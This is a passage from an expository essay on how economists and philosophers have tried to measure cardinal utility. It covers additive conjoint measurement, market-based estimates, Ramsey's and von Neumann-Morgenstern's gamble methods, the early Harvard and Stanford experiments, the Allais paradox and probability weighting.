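A difficulty arises when both trades would leave her worse off, since she would rather keep what she has. Baccelli and Mongin give two replies. The experimenter can insist that she make one of the trades, as experimenters routinely put people in artificial situations and tell them to decide. Alternatively, he can ask about the same trades in the opposite direction, where both are improvements, and use the reversal condition to infer her preference between the original trades. The second reply is easier to carry out, but it cannot test the reversal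 condition because it assumes that the condition holds.

Baccelli and Mongin see Suppes's position as a more radical break with ordinalism than Lange's. Lange gave up the claim that preferences only rank options, but he still thought that choices could reveal only such a ranking. Suppes rejected both claims. He also hoped to obtain utility differences from gambles and from the frequencies of repeated choices. Of his proposals, Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend only the one about riskless exchanges, because its axioms are themselves about preference differences. They do not show this axiom by axiom. Suppes never tried the method on anyone, and in 1965 he and Duncan Luce wrote that they knew of no experiments that had done so.

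A further problem, which also arose with Frisch's two occasions, is that the housewife is choosing between two pairs of appliances: a waffle iron with a waxer, or a toaster with a blender. Baccelli and Mongin accept this description and use it to answer the complaint that nobody can hold two alternatives at once. But her choice compares u(waffle iron) − u(toaster) with u(blender) − u(waxer) only if the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its members. A housewife who uses her toaster and blender together every morning may choose that pair for the combination, even if she would say that getting the waffle iron in place of the toaster is the greater improvement. Turning comparisons of changes into choices thus seems to require additive separability, which raises the question of what can be done with that assumption alone.

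### Measuring one good with another

Gérard Debreu, in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960), and Luce and John Tukey, in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), gave conditions on an agent's ranking of bundles under which her utility for x loaves and y eggs can be written as a sum of two parts, f(x) + g(y). The resulting scale is cardinal, although the interviewer never asks her to compare changes.

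This may seem to contradict the earlier result that rankings of bundles cannot identify a scale. But that result allowed any increasing transformation, and most transformations turn a sum into something else. Squaring √x + √y gives x + y + 2√(xy), which no longer separates into a part for bread and a part for eggs. Adams and Fagot (1956), in *A Model of Riskless Choice*, sketch the general argument. Let U and V be two additive utility functions for the same ranking, both set to zero at the same bundle. Since they rank bundles alike, V = φ(U) for some increasing function φ. Since both are additive,

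φ(s + t) = φ(s) + φ(t),

where s is the utility from bread and t the utility from eggs under U. If s and t vary continuously over some range, an increasing function can satisfy this equation only by being a straight line through the origin. So V is U in different units.

A ranking can have an additive utility only if it satisfies independence, which means that if the agent prefers one amount of bread to another when she has six eggs, she must also prefer it when she has twelve. This holds automatically for goods she always wants more of. The ranking must also satisfy a more demanding condition called double cancellation. For any amounts of the two goods, if (x₁, x₂) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂), and (y₁, z₂) is at least as good as (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) must be at least as good as (z₁, y₂). If we write the first two comparisons as sums of utilities and add them together, the terms for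 y₁ and x₂ appear on both sides and cancel, leaving the third comparison.

An employer's choice between job applicants illustrates the condition. The applicants differ in intelligence and social ability, each of which is high, middling or low. The employer prefers high intelligence with middling social ability to the reverse, so the gap between high and middling matters more to him in intelligence than in social ability. He also prefers middling intelligence with low social ability to the reverse, so the gap between middling and low matters more in intelligence too. The whole gap from high to low must then also matter more in intelligence, and he should prefer high intelligence with low social ability to the reverse. Adams and Fagot construct a ranking of the nine alternatives that is transitive and satisfies independence but reverses this last preference, so no additive utility fits it.

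Debreu's theorem also assumes a version of continuity, and Luce and Tukey's assumes versions of solvability and the Archimedean condition. These assumptions serve the same purpose as before. Debreu showed that when three or more goods matter to the agent, double cancellation need not be a separate axiom. It is enough that her ranking of combinations of any group of goods does not depend on how much she has of the others.

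The interviewer can now build a standard sequence by asking only about indifference between bundles. He uses the change from 4 eggs to 9 eggs as his unit, and asks how many loaves the agent would need with 4 eggs to be as well off as with 1 loaf and 9 eggs. Suppose the agent answers as follows.

| With 9 eggs | Equally good with 4 eggs |
|---|---|
| 1 loaf | 4 loaves |
| 4 loaves | 9 loaves |
| 9 loaves | 16 loaves |

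Under additivity, the first row means that f(4) − f(1) = g(9) − g(4). The second and third rows mean that f(9) − f(4) and f(16) − f(9) also equal this amount. So 1, 4, 9 and 16 loaves are equally spaced in utility, and the marginal utility of bread is falling. The interviewer can also use the change from 1 loaf to 4 loaves to mark off equal steps in eggs. If that gives 4, 9 and 16 eggs, double cancellation predicts that 9 loaves with 4 eggs should be exactly as good as 1 loaf with 16 eggs, since each bundle is two steps above 1 loaf with 4 eggs. He has not yet asked her to compare these bundles. If she disagrees with the prediction, her utility is not additive in bread and eggs.

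### When the goods interact

Adams and Fagot illustrate a failure of independence with shoes and gloves. A person who has a right shoe would rather add a left shoe than a left glove, but if she has a right glove, she would rather add the left glove. Whether the left shoe or the left glove has more utility therefore depends on what it is paired with.

Complementary goods can also defeat the method, even when more of each is always better. Suppose a loaf of bread and a portion of cheese are each worth one unit to someone, and each pair of the two adds another unit. Independence holds, so a quick check would not reveal the problem. If the interviewer uses the change from 4 to 6 portions of cheese as the measuring rod, he gets the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 loaves. If he uses the change from 10 to 12 portions, he gets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The marginal utility of bread appears to fall after the fourth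 loaf in the first sequence and to stay constant in the second. This happens partly because, with only 4 portions of cheese, a fifth loaf has nothing to go with it. The utility of the first rod also changes, because the extra cheese becomes more useful once there are more than 4 loaves.

Some kinds of complementarity don't cause this trouble. If an agent's utility for x loaves of bread and y eggs is √(xy), the two goods are complementary in the sense of Edgeworth and Pareto. But the logarithm of this utility, ½ log x + ½ log y, is additive and ranks bundles in the same order, so the agent will pass every test of additivity. The quantities 1, 2, 4 and 8 loaves will form a standard sequence when measured against the change from 4 to 8 eggs.

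Now suppose an interviewer also asks this agent to compare changes directly, in a kitchen that always has 4 eggs, and her answers match the differences in √(xy). The rise from 1 loaf to 2 is worth 0.83 units, from 2 to 4 it is worth 1.17, and from 4 to 8 it is worth 1.66. She will call the last by far the greatest improvement, although all three were equal on the scale derived from her trade-offs. She has contradicted no axiom, because her ranking of bundles satisfies the conditions for an additive utility and her ranking of changes satisfies those for a difference scale. But marginal utility falls at different rates on the two scales. Adams and Fagot had warned that scales from different theories go by the same name, and that whether they coincide is an empirical question.

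There is some evidence of such a split in judgements about people. Participants in Birnbaum (1974) rated how likeable a hypothetical person would be, given two adjectives describing that person. The effect of one adjective depended on the other, but rescaling the ratings without changing their order could have removed this interaction, just as taking logarithms removes it from √(xy). Birnbaum therefore also asked for differences in likeableness. Ratings of the difference between two single adjectives fitted a model in which people subtract one value from the other. But when participants compared two persons described by two adjectives each, even the order of their judgements was inconsistent with additive models. He concluded that the interaction was real and that rescaling it away would be a mistake. These experiments measured likeableness rather than utility, and participants made no choices,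 but the results show that an additive scale can fit people's ranking of whole alternatives and still misdescribe how they judge the differences.

### Sixteen applicants for a job

Adams and Fagot developed their theory alongside an experiment at Stanford University. They asked subjects to imagine they were employers choosing among applicants for executive positions. Each applicant had one of four levels of intelligence and one of four levels of ability to handle people, with each level covering a quarter of the people in similar jobs. This gave 16 hypothetical applicants and 120 pairs, and subjects said which applicant they preferred in each pair.

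Most of these questions are weak tests of additivity. In 84 of the 120 pairs, one applicant is at least as good as the other on both abilities and better on one, so the answer is obvious if more ability is better. The other 36 pairs are informative because each applicant is ahead on one ability, so the subject has to weigh a gap in intelligence against a gap in social ability. Under the additive model, he must do so consistently from one pair to the next.

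Adams and Fagot report a result of Dana Scott and Suppes that no finite list of conditions like double cancellation is enough to guarantee an additive utility for finite sets of every size, because larger sets allow longer chains of inequalities that cancel out. So Adams and Fagot give a mechanical procedure for checking whether an additive utility fits a person's answers. They write each preference as an inequality between sums, with one unknown for each level of each ability, and then eliminate the unknowns one at a time. If this leads to 0 > 0, no additive utility fits. Otherwise one does, and working backwards yields suitable numbers.

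Adams and Fagot found that, by assuming additivity, they could always deduce a subject's whole set of preferences from six to eight of them. With transitivity alone, they would have needed 15. The additive model therefore predicted much that a plain ranking could not. But this kind of deduction makes sense only for answers that already fit the model, so the figures measure how informative additivity is when it holds, not how often people depart from it.

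The experiment could not easily have produced a cardinal scale, even from a perfectly consistent subject. Strict preferences narrow the utilities only to wide ranges. Adams and Fagot calculate that with four levels of each ability, the subject would have to be exactly indifferent in at least five independent comparisons for the scale to be unique. If one gap in utility is √2 times another, no finite number of answers can establish that ratio.

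Adams and Fagot also acknowledged that the subject, who is the measuring instrument, can be imprecise. A person may fail to notice small differences in utility, just as a balance with a little friction fails to register small differences in weight. He can then be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefer A to C. This is a bigger problem for standard sequences than for a simple ranking, because every mark on the scale depends on a judgement of exact indifference. The interviewer starts each new question from the answer to the last, so an error in one mark shifts all the marks above it. Adams and Fagot suggested that one might attribute irregular violations to such errors and treat regular ones as evidence against additivity, but they saw no rigid rule for telling the two apart.

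### Estimates from what people buy

Frisch and Fisher had used additive separability decades earlier to estimate marginal utility from market data. In the statistical part of his 1926 paper, Frisch took sugar as the measuring good and studied purchases by members of a Paris cooperative. He assumed that the marginal utility of sugar depends only on how much sugar a person consumes. Since a shopper's marginal utilities are proportional to prices, the marginal utility of money equals the marginal utility of sugar divided by the price of sugar. If a family's income rises by a quarter and the price of sugar rises by half relative to other prices, but the family still buys the same amount of sugar, its marginal utility of sugar has not changed. Its marginal utility of money must therefore have fallen by a third.

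Fisher's essay *A Statistical Method for Measuring "Marginal Utility"* (1927) used two measuring goods, food and housing, to compare a poor family with a rich one in the same country through a third family abroad. Suppose food costs twice as much abroad and housing costs the same. If the family abroad eats as much as the poor family, food has the same marginal utility for both, but a pound buys only half as much food abroad, so money is worth half as much to the family there. If that family also has the same housing as the rich family, money is worth the same to those two families. A pound is therefore worth half as much to the rich family as to the poor one. The argument requires all three families to have the same tastes, and the utilities of food and housing to be independent. Frisch's monograph *New Methods of Measuring Marginal Utility* (1932) extended his own approach with further techniques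 and American household budgets.

Critics of these studies could reply that the separability assumptions fixed the utility scale. Adams and Fagot observe that Fisher and Frisch's "independence" between goods amounts to full additivity, which is much stronger than the independence condition on rankings. If an additive utility represents the shoppers' ranking of bundles, the calculation returns it, whether or not it describes how they would judge changes. The formula returns a number even when no additive utility represents the ranking.

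Additivity has testable consequences. Angus Deaton, in *A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences* (1974), showed that when people buy many goods and their utility is additive, the response of each purchase to its own price must be roughly proportional to its response to income. If demand for restaurant meals grows twice as fast with income as demand for clothes, it should also fall about twice as fast when the price goes up. The common ratio between these responses is used to estimate how quickly the marginal utility of money falls. Deaton argued that actual demand does not follow this pattern. If he is right, there is no common ratio from which to make the estimate.

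Samuelson applied separability to dates in *A Note on Measurement of Utility* (1937). He considered a person who has a fixed sum to spend over a given period and earns interest on whatever he has not yet spent. Suppose the person maximises the sum of the utilities of spending at each date, with later utilities discounted at a constant rate. In a version with two years, he moves money from this year to the next until

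u′(spending this year) = δ(1 + r) · u′(spending next year),

where u′ is marginal utility, r the interest rate and δ the weight he gives to next year's utility. If he spends equal amounts when interest is 5%, then δ must be 1/1.05. If at 26% he would spend £1,000 this year and £1,440 next year, the marginal utility of money at £1,440 is 1.05/1.26, or five-sixths, of what it is at £1,000. By varying the sum and the interest rate one could trace the whole curve, and unlike Frisch's family, this person's impatience would not distort it.

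Samuelson did not believe that people maximise such a sum. He called the assumption completely arbitrary, since it requires satisfaction at each moment to depend only on consumption at that moment. Habits carried over from one year to the next would violate this requirement, as they would for Frisch's family. He also disavowed any connection between utility in this sense and welfare, so Pigou would have needed a further argument that the resulting curve measures how well off people are before using it to argue for redistribution.

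## What do choices between gambles reveal about utility?

Additive scales fail when goods affect one another, as bread and cheese do, or when one year's habits affect the next year's spending. The outcomes of a gamble cannot interact like this, because only one of them happens. Someone who holds an even chance of a ham or three cinema tickets will never have both, so the ham cannot make the tickets more or less enjoyable. Choices between gambles are therefore a promising basis for an additive utility scale.

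### Ramsey's even chance

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out such a method in *Truth and Probability*, an essay written in 1926, the same year as Frisch's axioms. Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly people believe things. The traditional test is to offer someone a bet and find the lowest odds she will accept. He thought this test was sound but inexact, partly because money has diminishing marginal utility and some people love or hate the excitement of betting. Tiny stakes would reduce the effect of diminishing marginal utility, but people may not think such a bet is worth the trouble.

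Ramsey could not measure belief without also measuring utility, because whether someone accepts a bet depends on both. Someone who turns down a bet may doubt that she will win, or she may not much want the prize. Bradley (2004) describes this in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* as the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire.

Ramsey first imagined a person who is certain about everything. An interviewer with "the power of the Almighty" could offer her any possible course of the world and learn how she ranks them all. But Ramsey saw that this ranking would still give no meaning to the claim that the difference in value between α and β equals the difference between γ and δ. This is the ordinalists' result, and Ramsey overcame this limit by letting the person be uncertain.

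His method needs a proposition p whose truth she does not care about in itself. Ramsey called such a proposition ethically neutral: two worlds that differ only in whether p is true are equally good to her. "My team will win on Saturday" will not do for a football fan. The interviewer must then find a neutral p that she believes to degree one half. Suppose she prefers α to β, but is indifferent between these two options:

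- α if p is true, β if p is false
- β if p is true, α if p is false

If she thought p more likely than not, she would choose the first option, which gives the better outcome if p is true. Since she is indifferent, she must think p exactly as likely as not. The interviewer learns this without knowing how much better α is than β.

With an even chance available, he can compare differences. Suppose she is indifferent between "α if p, δ if not" and "β if p, γ if not". Switching from the first to the second costs her the difference between α and β if p is true, and gains her the difference between γ and δ if p is false. MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, set out the algebra. Since both probabilities are one half, they drop out of the equation, leaving

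u(α) + u(δ) = u(β) + u(γ), and so u(α) − u(β) = u(γ) − u(δ).

The woman in the previous section marked off equal improvements at £100, £400, £900 and £1,600. If her choices between gambles yield the same scale, she should find a sure £400 as good as an even chance of £100 or £900. She should also be indifferent between an even chance of £100 or £1,600 and an even chance of £400 or £900.

Ramsey's axioms resemble the conditions for ranking changes. Equality of differences must be transitive and must not depend on which even-chance proposition the interviewer uses. Any two values must have a midpoint. Ramsey also assumed continuity and an Archimedean condition. These axioms fix the values, which he could then use to measure any other belief. If a person is indifferent between α for certain and a bet that gives β if q is true and γ if it is false, her degree of belief in q is (α − γ)/(β − γ).

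He did not work out the proof, which he compared to calculating seven decimal places of a result valid only to two. He answered the objection that nobody can measure how a person would act in circumstances that never arise. He pointed out that physicists constantly measure such things. For example, the electric intensity at a point is the force that would act on a unit charge placed there.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

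The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reached a similar scale in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and added a proof in the edition of 1947. They took probabilities as given, so their agent ranks gambles with known odds. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may be prizes or further gambles. In its modern form the theorem has four axioms. Two are the familiar completeness and transitivity, now applied to the agent's ranking of gambles. The other two involve probabilities:

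- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, she finds A at least as good as B exactly when she finds pA + (1 − p)C at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

Continuity rules out an agent who would refuse any chance of the worst outcome, however small, for a chance to improve on the middle one. In the usual argument for independence, the agent gets C if a coin lands tails, and whichever of A or B she chose if it lands heads. Her choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so she should choose as she would between A and B alone. The argument is persuasive, but many people violate independence when they answer a pair of questions that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

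If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, she has a utility function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Her preferences determine u except for its unit and zero point, which can be chosen arbitrarily.

For prizes between £0 and £100, the proof goes roughly as follows. By continuity, each sum x is as good to her as some gamble between £100 and £0. Let u(x) be the probability of £100 in that gamble. This probability is unique because independence implies that she prefers a higher chance of the better prize.

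Now take a gamble that gives x with probability q and y with probability 1 − q. By independence, we can replace x with its matching gamble, and the whole will be exactly as good to her as before. The same goes for y. The only prizes left are £100 and £0, and the total probability of £100 is

q·u(x) + (1 − q)·u(y).

She ranks gambles between £100 and £0 by the chance of £100, so she ranks the original gambles by this number, which is their expected utility. The proof assumes that she cares only about the total probability of each prize, not the number of stages in the gamble.

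To see why the scale is unique, let v be any other function whose expected value ranks gambles as she does. Since x is exactly as good to her as a chance u(x) of £100,

v(x) = u(x)·v(100) + [1 − u(x)]·v(0) = v(0) + [v(100) − v(0)]·u(x).

So v is a positive affine transformation of u. Squaring u would preserve her ranking of sure sums, but ranking gambles by the average of the squares would put some of them in a different order.

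### A scale from three answers

One way for an interviewer to use the theorem is the standard gamble, in which he fixes the prizes and asks for a probability. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* (Moscati, 2016) gives the example of someone who finds $600 for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of $1,000 and a 40% chance of $500. If u($500) is 0 and u($1,000) is 1, then u($600) equals the probability she named, 0.6.

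Alternatively, the interviewer can fix the gamble and ask the respondent for its certainty equivalent, the sure sum she finds exactly as good. This format suits people who understand sums of money better than percentages, and the interviewer can build a whole scale from even-chance gambles. Suppose he sets u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, and she answers as follows.

| Even chance of | Certainty equivalent | Utility of that sum |
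|---|---|---|
| £0 or £100 | £25 | ½·0 + ½·1 = 0.5 |
| £0 or £25 | £6.25 | ½·0 + ½·0.5 = 0.25 |
| £25 or £100 | £56.25 | ½·0.5 + ½·1 = 0.75 |

The four steps between £0 and £100 add equal utility, but they span £6.25, £18.75, £31.25 and £43.75. On average, a pound in the first step therefore adds seven times as much utility as a pound in the last. The five endpoints of these steps all lie on the curve u = √(x/100).

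The interviewer could have drawn a curve through any three answers in increasing order, so he needs a fourth to check them. An even chance of £6.25 or £56.25 has expected utility ½·0.25 + ½·0.75 = 0.5, the same as £25, so its certainty equivalent must be £25. If she names £30, no utility function fits all four answers.

The prediction comes from the independence axiom, which lets her replace £6.25 with an even chance of £0 or £25, and £56.25 with an even chance of £25 or £100. She then has a half chance of £25, and otherwise an even chance of £0 or £100, which she has already said is as good as £25.

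The check can also detect some agents who do not give equal weight to two equally likely prizes. If an agent always gives the better prize a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6, the answers in the table would put £6.25, £25 and £56.25 at 0.16, 0.4 and 0.64 on her scale. The fourth gamble would be worth 0.352, which is less than the 0.4 for £25, so she would name a sum below £25.

### Poker dice at Harvard

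Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1948 that economists could test the theory by measuring utility with some gambles and using the results to predict choices among others. Frederick Mosteller, a Harvard statistician, and Philip Nogee, a graduate student in psychology, tried this and reported their findings in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951).

Their subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, who played for small sums of real money between February and May 1949. The experimenters showed a poker-dice hand such as 66431, and a player could either roll five dice against it or decline to bet. If he beat the hand, he won a stated prize of between 2.5 cents and $5.07. Otherwise he lost 5 cents. The chances of beating the seven hands used ranged from two-thirds to just under 1%, and the players knew the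 odds.

Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of no change at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at −1. If a player is indifferent between refusing and betting for a prize M that he wins with probability p, then

p·u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, and so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

If the chance of winning is one-third, for example, the prize that makes him indifferent has a utility of 2. Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize instead of the odds because they thought people were more familiar with money than with probabilities. They repeated the offers because players did not always give the same answer, and they counted a player as indifferent at the prize for which he accepted the gamble half the time.

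Moscati reports that Mosteller and Nogee obtained a utility curve for every subject except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves mostly showed falling marginal utility, while the Guardsmen's mostly showed rising marginal utility. The Harvard Crimson had already reported in 1950 that the students insisted on fair odds before betting, while the Guardsmen would bet at worse than fair odds. Mosteller and Nogee used the curves to predict choices in a more complicated game with two hands. They admitted that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", but thought their general direction was correct.

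### Nonsense dice at Stanford

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) raised three objections to this design in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*. Mosteller and Nogee had assigned numbers by a formula, but had not systematically checked whether the gaps between those numbers predicted further choices. One option was nearly always to refuse the bet, so any pleasure or discomfort in gambling itself would distort the utility curve. Mosteller and Nogee had also assumed that the players' own probabilities matched the true odds.

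The third objection is serious because a single answer cannot show whether a player's marginal utility is falling or he underweights his chance of winning. Suppose a player with a one-third chance of winning is indifferent when the prize is 14 cents, although a fair prize would be 10 cents. If he treats the chance as one-third, u(14¢) is 2 and his marginal utility is falling. But if he treats it as about 0.26, his utility could be proportional to money.

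Davidson and colleagues therefore returned to Ramsey's approach. In pilot sessions, subjects often preferred to have the better prize on heads, so the experimenters could not assume that subjects treated a coin toss as an even chance. They had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. To test whether a subject treated the two syllables as equally likely, they checked that he, when offered two gambles, chose the one with the slightly higher total, no matter which syllable carried the larger prize. All nineteen subjects, male Stanford students, passed the test.

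The experimenters set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and that of winning 6 cents at 1. They then looked for four more sums, c, d, f and g, that would be equally spaced in utility. The following indifferences are enough to determine these sums.

| Even chance of | As good as | Utility | If utility were proportional to money | Subject 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6¢ or c | −4¢ for certain | u(c) = −3 | −14¢ | −11¢ to −10¢ |
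| d or c | 6¢ or −4¢ | u(d) = 3 | 16¢ | 11¢ to 12¢ |
| d or f | 6¢ or c | u(f) = −5 | −24¢ | −18¢ to −15¢ |
| g or f | 6¢ or −4¢ | u(g) = 5 | 26¢ | 14¢ to 18¢ |

The experimenters changed the sums by whole cents and noted where the subject switched, so the answers give ranges. Most choices were between two gambles, so any general liking for gambling would affect both options equally. The experimenters settled the bets only at the end to keep early wins and losses from influencing later choices.

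The theory requires nine further indifferences among the six sums, and these indifferences serve as checks. For example, an even chance of 6¢ or f should be as good as an even chance of −4¢ or c. Davidson and colleagues found that for fifteen of the nineteen subjects, every prediction held within the limits of accuracy, apart from some that involved a sure sum. Twelve of the fifteen utility curves were not straight lines. The experimenters measured eight subjects again days or weeks later, and seven gave substantially consistent answers.

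Subject 1's utility curve predicted his choices between two gambles more accurately than a calculation of average winnings. The first gamble offered an even chance of losing 4¢ or winning x, and the second an even chance of winning 6¢ or 11¢. Someone maximising average winnings would take the first gamble only if x was above 21¢. The subject's curve implied that he would take it from 18¢ upwards, and he did.

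Of the four subjects who failed, two disliked gambling with their pay. The other two were tense, asked for advice and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. Because the failure was in the whole pattern of answers, Davidson and colleagues did not treat any single answer as the mistake.

The evidence for expected utility was still weak. Baccelli and Mongin note that the procedure's allowance for errors in the subjects' responses could also hide violations of the axioms, and that Suppes later acknowledged the data were inconclusive. The method also depends on having many closely spaced options, such as sums of money. Moscati describes a later experiment in which Davidson and Suppes offered seven music students gambles on classical records. So many choices were intransitive that even ranking the records was difficult.

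The experimenters also had some evidence for the third objection. They tested seven subjects with a die on which one syllable had a true chance of one-quarter. Five subjects had a consistent degree of belief that the syllable would come up, and for four of them it was below one-quarter.

### Caution or satiation?

Subject 1's curve rose as much between 6 cents and 11 or 12 cents as it did over the 10 cents between −4 and 6. If the curve measured marginal utility in the ordinary sense, each cent would be worth nearly twice as much to him after he had won the first six. Six cents seems unlikely to make money so much more useful to a student. More likely, the curve reflects how he felt about winning and losing small bets.

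The same doubt applies to larger sums. After the war, some economists thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived the utility of Jevons and Marshall. Daniel Ellsberg disagreed in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954). He argued that the old and new measures came from different operations and need not coincide. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made a related objection in *Games and Decisions* (1957), which Baccelli and Mongin endorse. It is easy to turn a comparison of even gambles into a comparison of utility differences, since

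½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x) exactly when u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

The axioms concern choices between gambles, not how much better one outcome is than another. Differences in the utility function u therefore describe the agent's attitude to risk, and interpreting them as differences in strength of preference requires a further axiom.

To see what could go wrong, let v be the utility scale we would infer from an agent's direct comparisons of changes. The scale we infer from her choices between gambles may be a nonlinear transformation of v, u = φ(v), where φ is an increasing function that expresses her attitude to risk. Consider two people, Anna and Ben, and sums of money x from £0 to £100.

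| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from comparing changes, v | √x | x |
| Attitude to risk, φ(v) | v | √v |
| Scale from gambles, u = φ(v) | √x | √x |
| Certainty equivalent of an even chance of £0 or £100 | £25 | £25 |
| Sum that divides £0 to £100 into two equal improvements | £25 | £50 |

Anna values each further pound less than the last, while Ben values every pound equally but is cautious about risk. They give identical answers to every question about gambles, and both satisfy all four axioms. If we infer marginal utility from those answers, we will conclude that it diminishes for both of them, which is wrong about Ben. In *Relative Risk Aversion* (1982), James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed measuring two scales, one from choices between gambles and one from strength of preference, and using the relation between them, φ, to describe the agent's attitude to risk. This would separate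 caution from the diminishing value of extra money, both of which can make someone averse to risking money.

The difference matters for Pigou's argument about redistribution. Moving money from rich to poor raises the sum of v in a society of Annas but leaves it unchanged in a society of Bens. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities if individual and social preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and society is indifferent whenever all its members are. He took this as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure welfare, and John Weymark later developed the objection. If Ben's welfare is v, adding up √v for a population of Bens gives extra weight to those who are worse off, whereas a utilitarian gives everyone's welfare equal weight.

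Harsanyi held that gambles show how much people want things, because we run greater risks for what matters more to us, and the size of the risk shows how much more it matters. He excluded people who gamble for the thrill. Ben is not one of them, yet his willingness to take risks misrepresents how he compares changes.

Harsanyi's conclusion therefore needs a premise that links the two kinds of answer. The premise is that if the agent finds the change from x to w as great an improvement as the change from z to y, she must be indifferent between an even chance of w or z and an even chance of x or y. If her v takes every value in some range, φ must then be a straight line, and the two scales coincide. Ben violates this premise. He finds going from £0 to £50 as great an improvement as going from £50 to £100, so he should find a sure £50 as good as an even chance of £0 or £100, but he would accept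 a sure £25 in place of that gamble.

One argument that Ben is making a mistake assumes that he faces many such gambles and cares about the total of v. He would then almost certainly do better in the long run by following the average of v. Ramsey explained degrees of belief in a similar way, by imagining that a person had to repeat the same action many times. But the argument against Ben has little force for a gamble he will face only once, and the four axioms don't require him to care about an imaginary total.

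A different defence denies that v has a meaning of its own. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome suggested that our idea of how much better one thing is than another may be too vague to fix a scale until we weigh outcomes against each other under uncertainty. Ramsey had gone further and defined equal differences by indifference between even gambles. This is reasonable for someone who has no settled answers about the size of changes. It is less convincing for Ben, whose answers about changes are consistent and single out £50 as the midpoint. For him, the definition would only change what we call marginal utility. An economist should still use √x to predict his insurance purchases, and x to find out whether an extra pound matters less to him when he is richer.

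## Can the scale be recovered when people break the axioms?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale depends on the independence axiom, which people violate in systematic ways. An interviewer who assumes the axiom holds will still get a utility scale from people's answers, but its shape will depend on which questions he asked.

### Allais's two questions

In 1953 Maurice Allais published what became the standard example. A respondent will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. She first chooses between lotteries A and B, then between C and D.

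| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| C | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| D | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people choose A, which guarantees them £1 million. They also choose D, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and £5 million is far more than £1 million. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so by independence these tickets should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

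No utility function fits both popular choices. With u(£0) set to 0, choosing A implies that 0.11·u(£1m) is greater than 0.10·u(£5m), and choosing D implies the opposite. An interviewer who asked only about A and B would conclude that the next four million pounds add less than a tenth of the utility of the first million, while one who asked only about C and D would conclude that they add more.

### One person, two utility curves

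Ordinary measurements have a similar problem. If expected utility holds, certainty questions (which ask for a certainty equivalent) and probability questions (standard gambles) give the same utility curve.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this in four experiments by asking each subject either a certainty question or a probability question, and later a related question of the other kind. Suppose someone finds £25 for sure as good as an even chance of £0 or £100. If later asked what chance of £100, otherwise £0, would be as good as £25 for sure, they should say 50%. In practice, probability questions gave systematically higher utilities than certainty questions.

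Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, show how large the gap can be. Their subjects imagined choosing between two operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live. The table sets the utility of 6 years at 0 and of 31.5 years at 1. It uses average answers, with linear interpolation between the points from the certainty questions.

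| Years of survival | Utility from certainty questions | Utility from probability questions |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 17.0 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 23.1 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The first 5.3 extra years provide less than a third of the utility of the whole range according to the certainty questions, but more than half according to the probability questions. The averages come from 41 people for certainty questions and 20 for probability questions, so part of the gap could reflect who answered.

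### Weighting probabilities

One explanation is that people do not give each prize a weight equal to its probability. Suppose a gamble gives x with probability p and otherwise a smaller prize y, with neither prize a loss. Its value to the agent may then be

w(p)·u(x) + [1 − w(p)]·u(y),

where the weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. Expected utility is the special case w(p) = p. Two well-known theories use this formula for such gambles: rank-dependent utility, and the prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

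Experiments typically find that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. On average w(1/3) is about 1/3, but w(2/3) is only about 0.51. In Tversky and Kahneman (1992), the median subject valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. With losses, people were instead cautious about small chances of losing and willing to gamble when a loss was almost certain. The same pattern appears over a wide range of stakes, so although a wavy enough utility curve could explain the two figures for gains, its waves would have to move whenever the stakes changed.

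Probability weighting can also explain Allais's example. With more than two prizes, w applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount. A and D can both be the better choice if 1 − w(0.99) is greater than w(0.11) − w(0.10), meaning that going from a 99% chance to certainty matters more than going from 10% to 11%.

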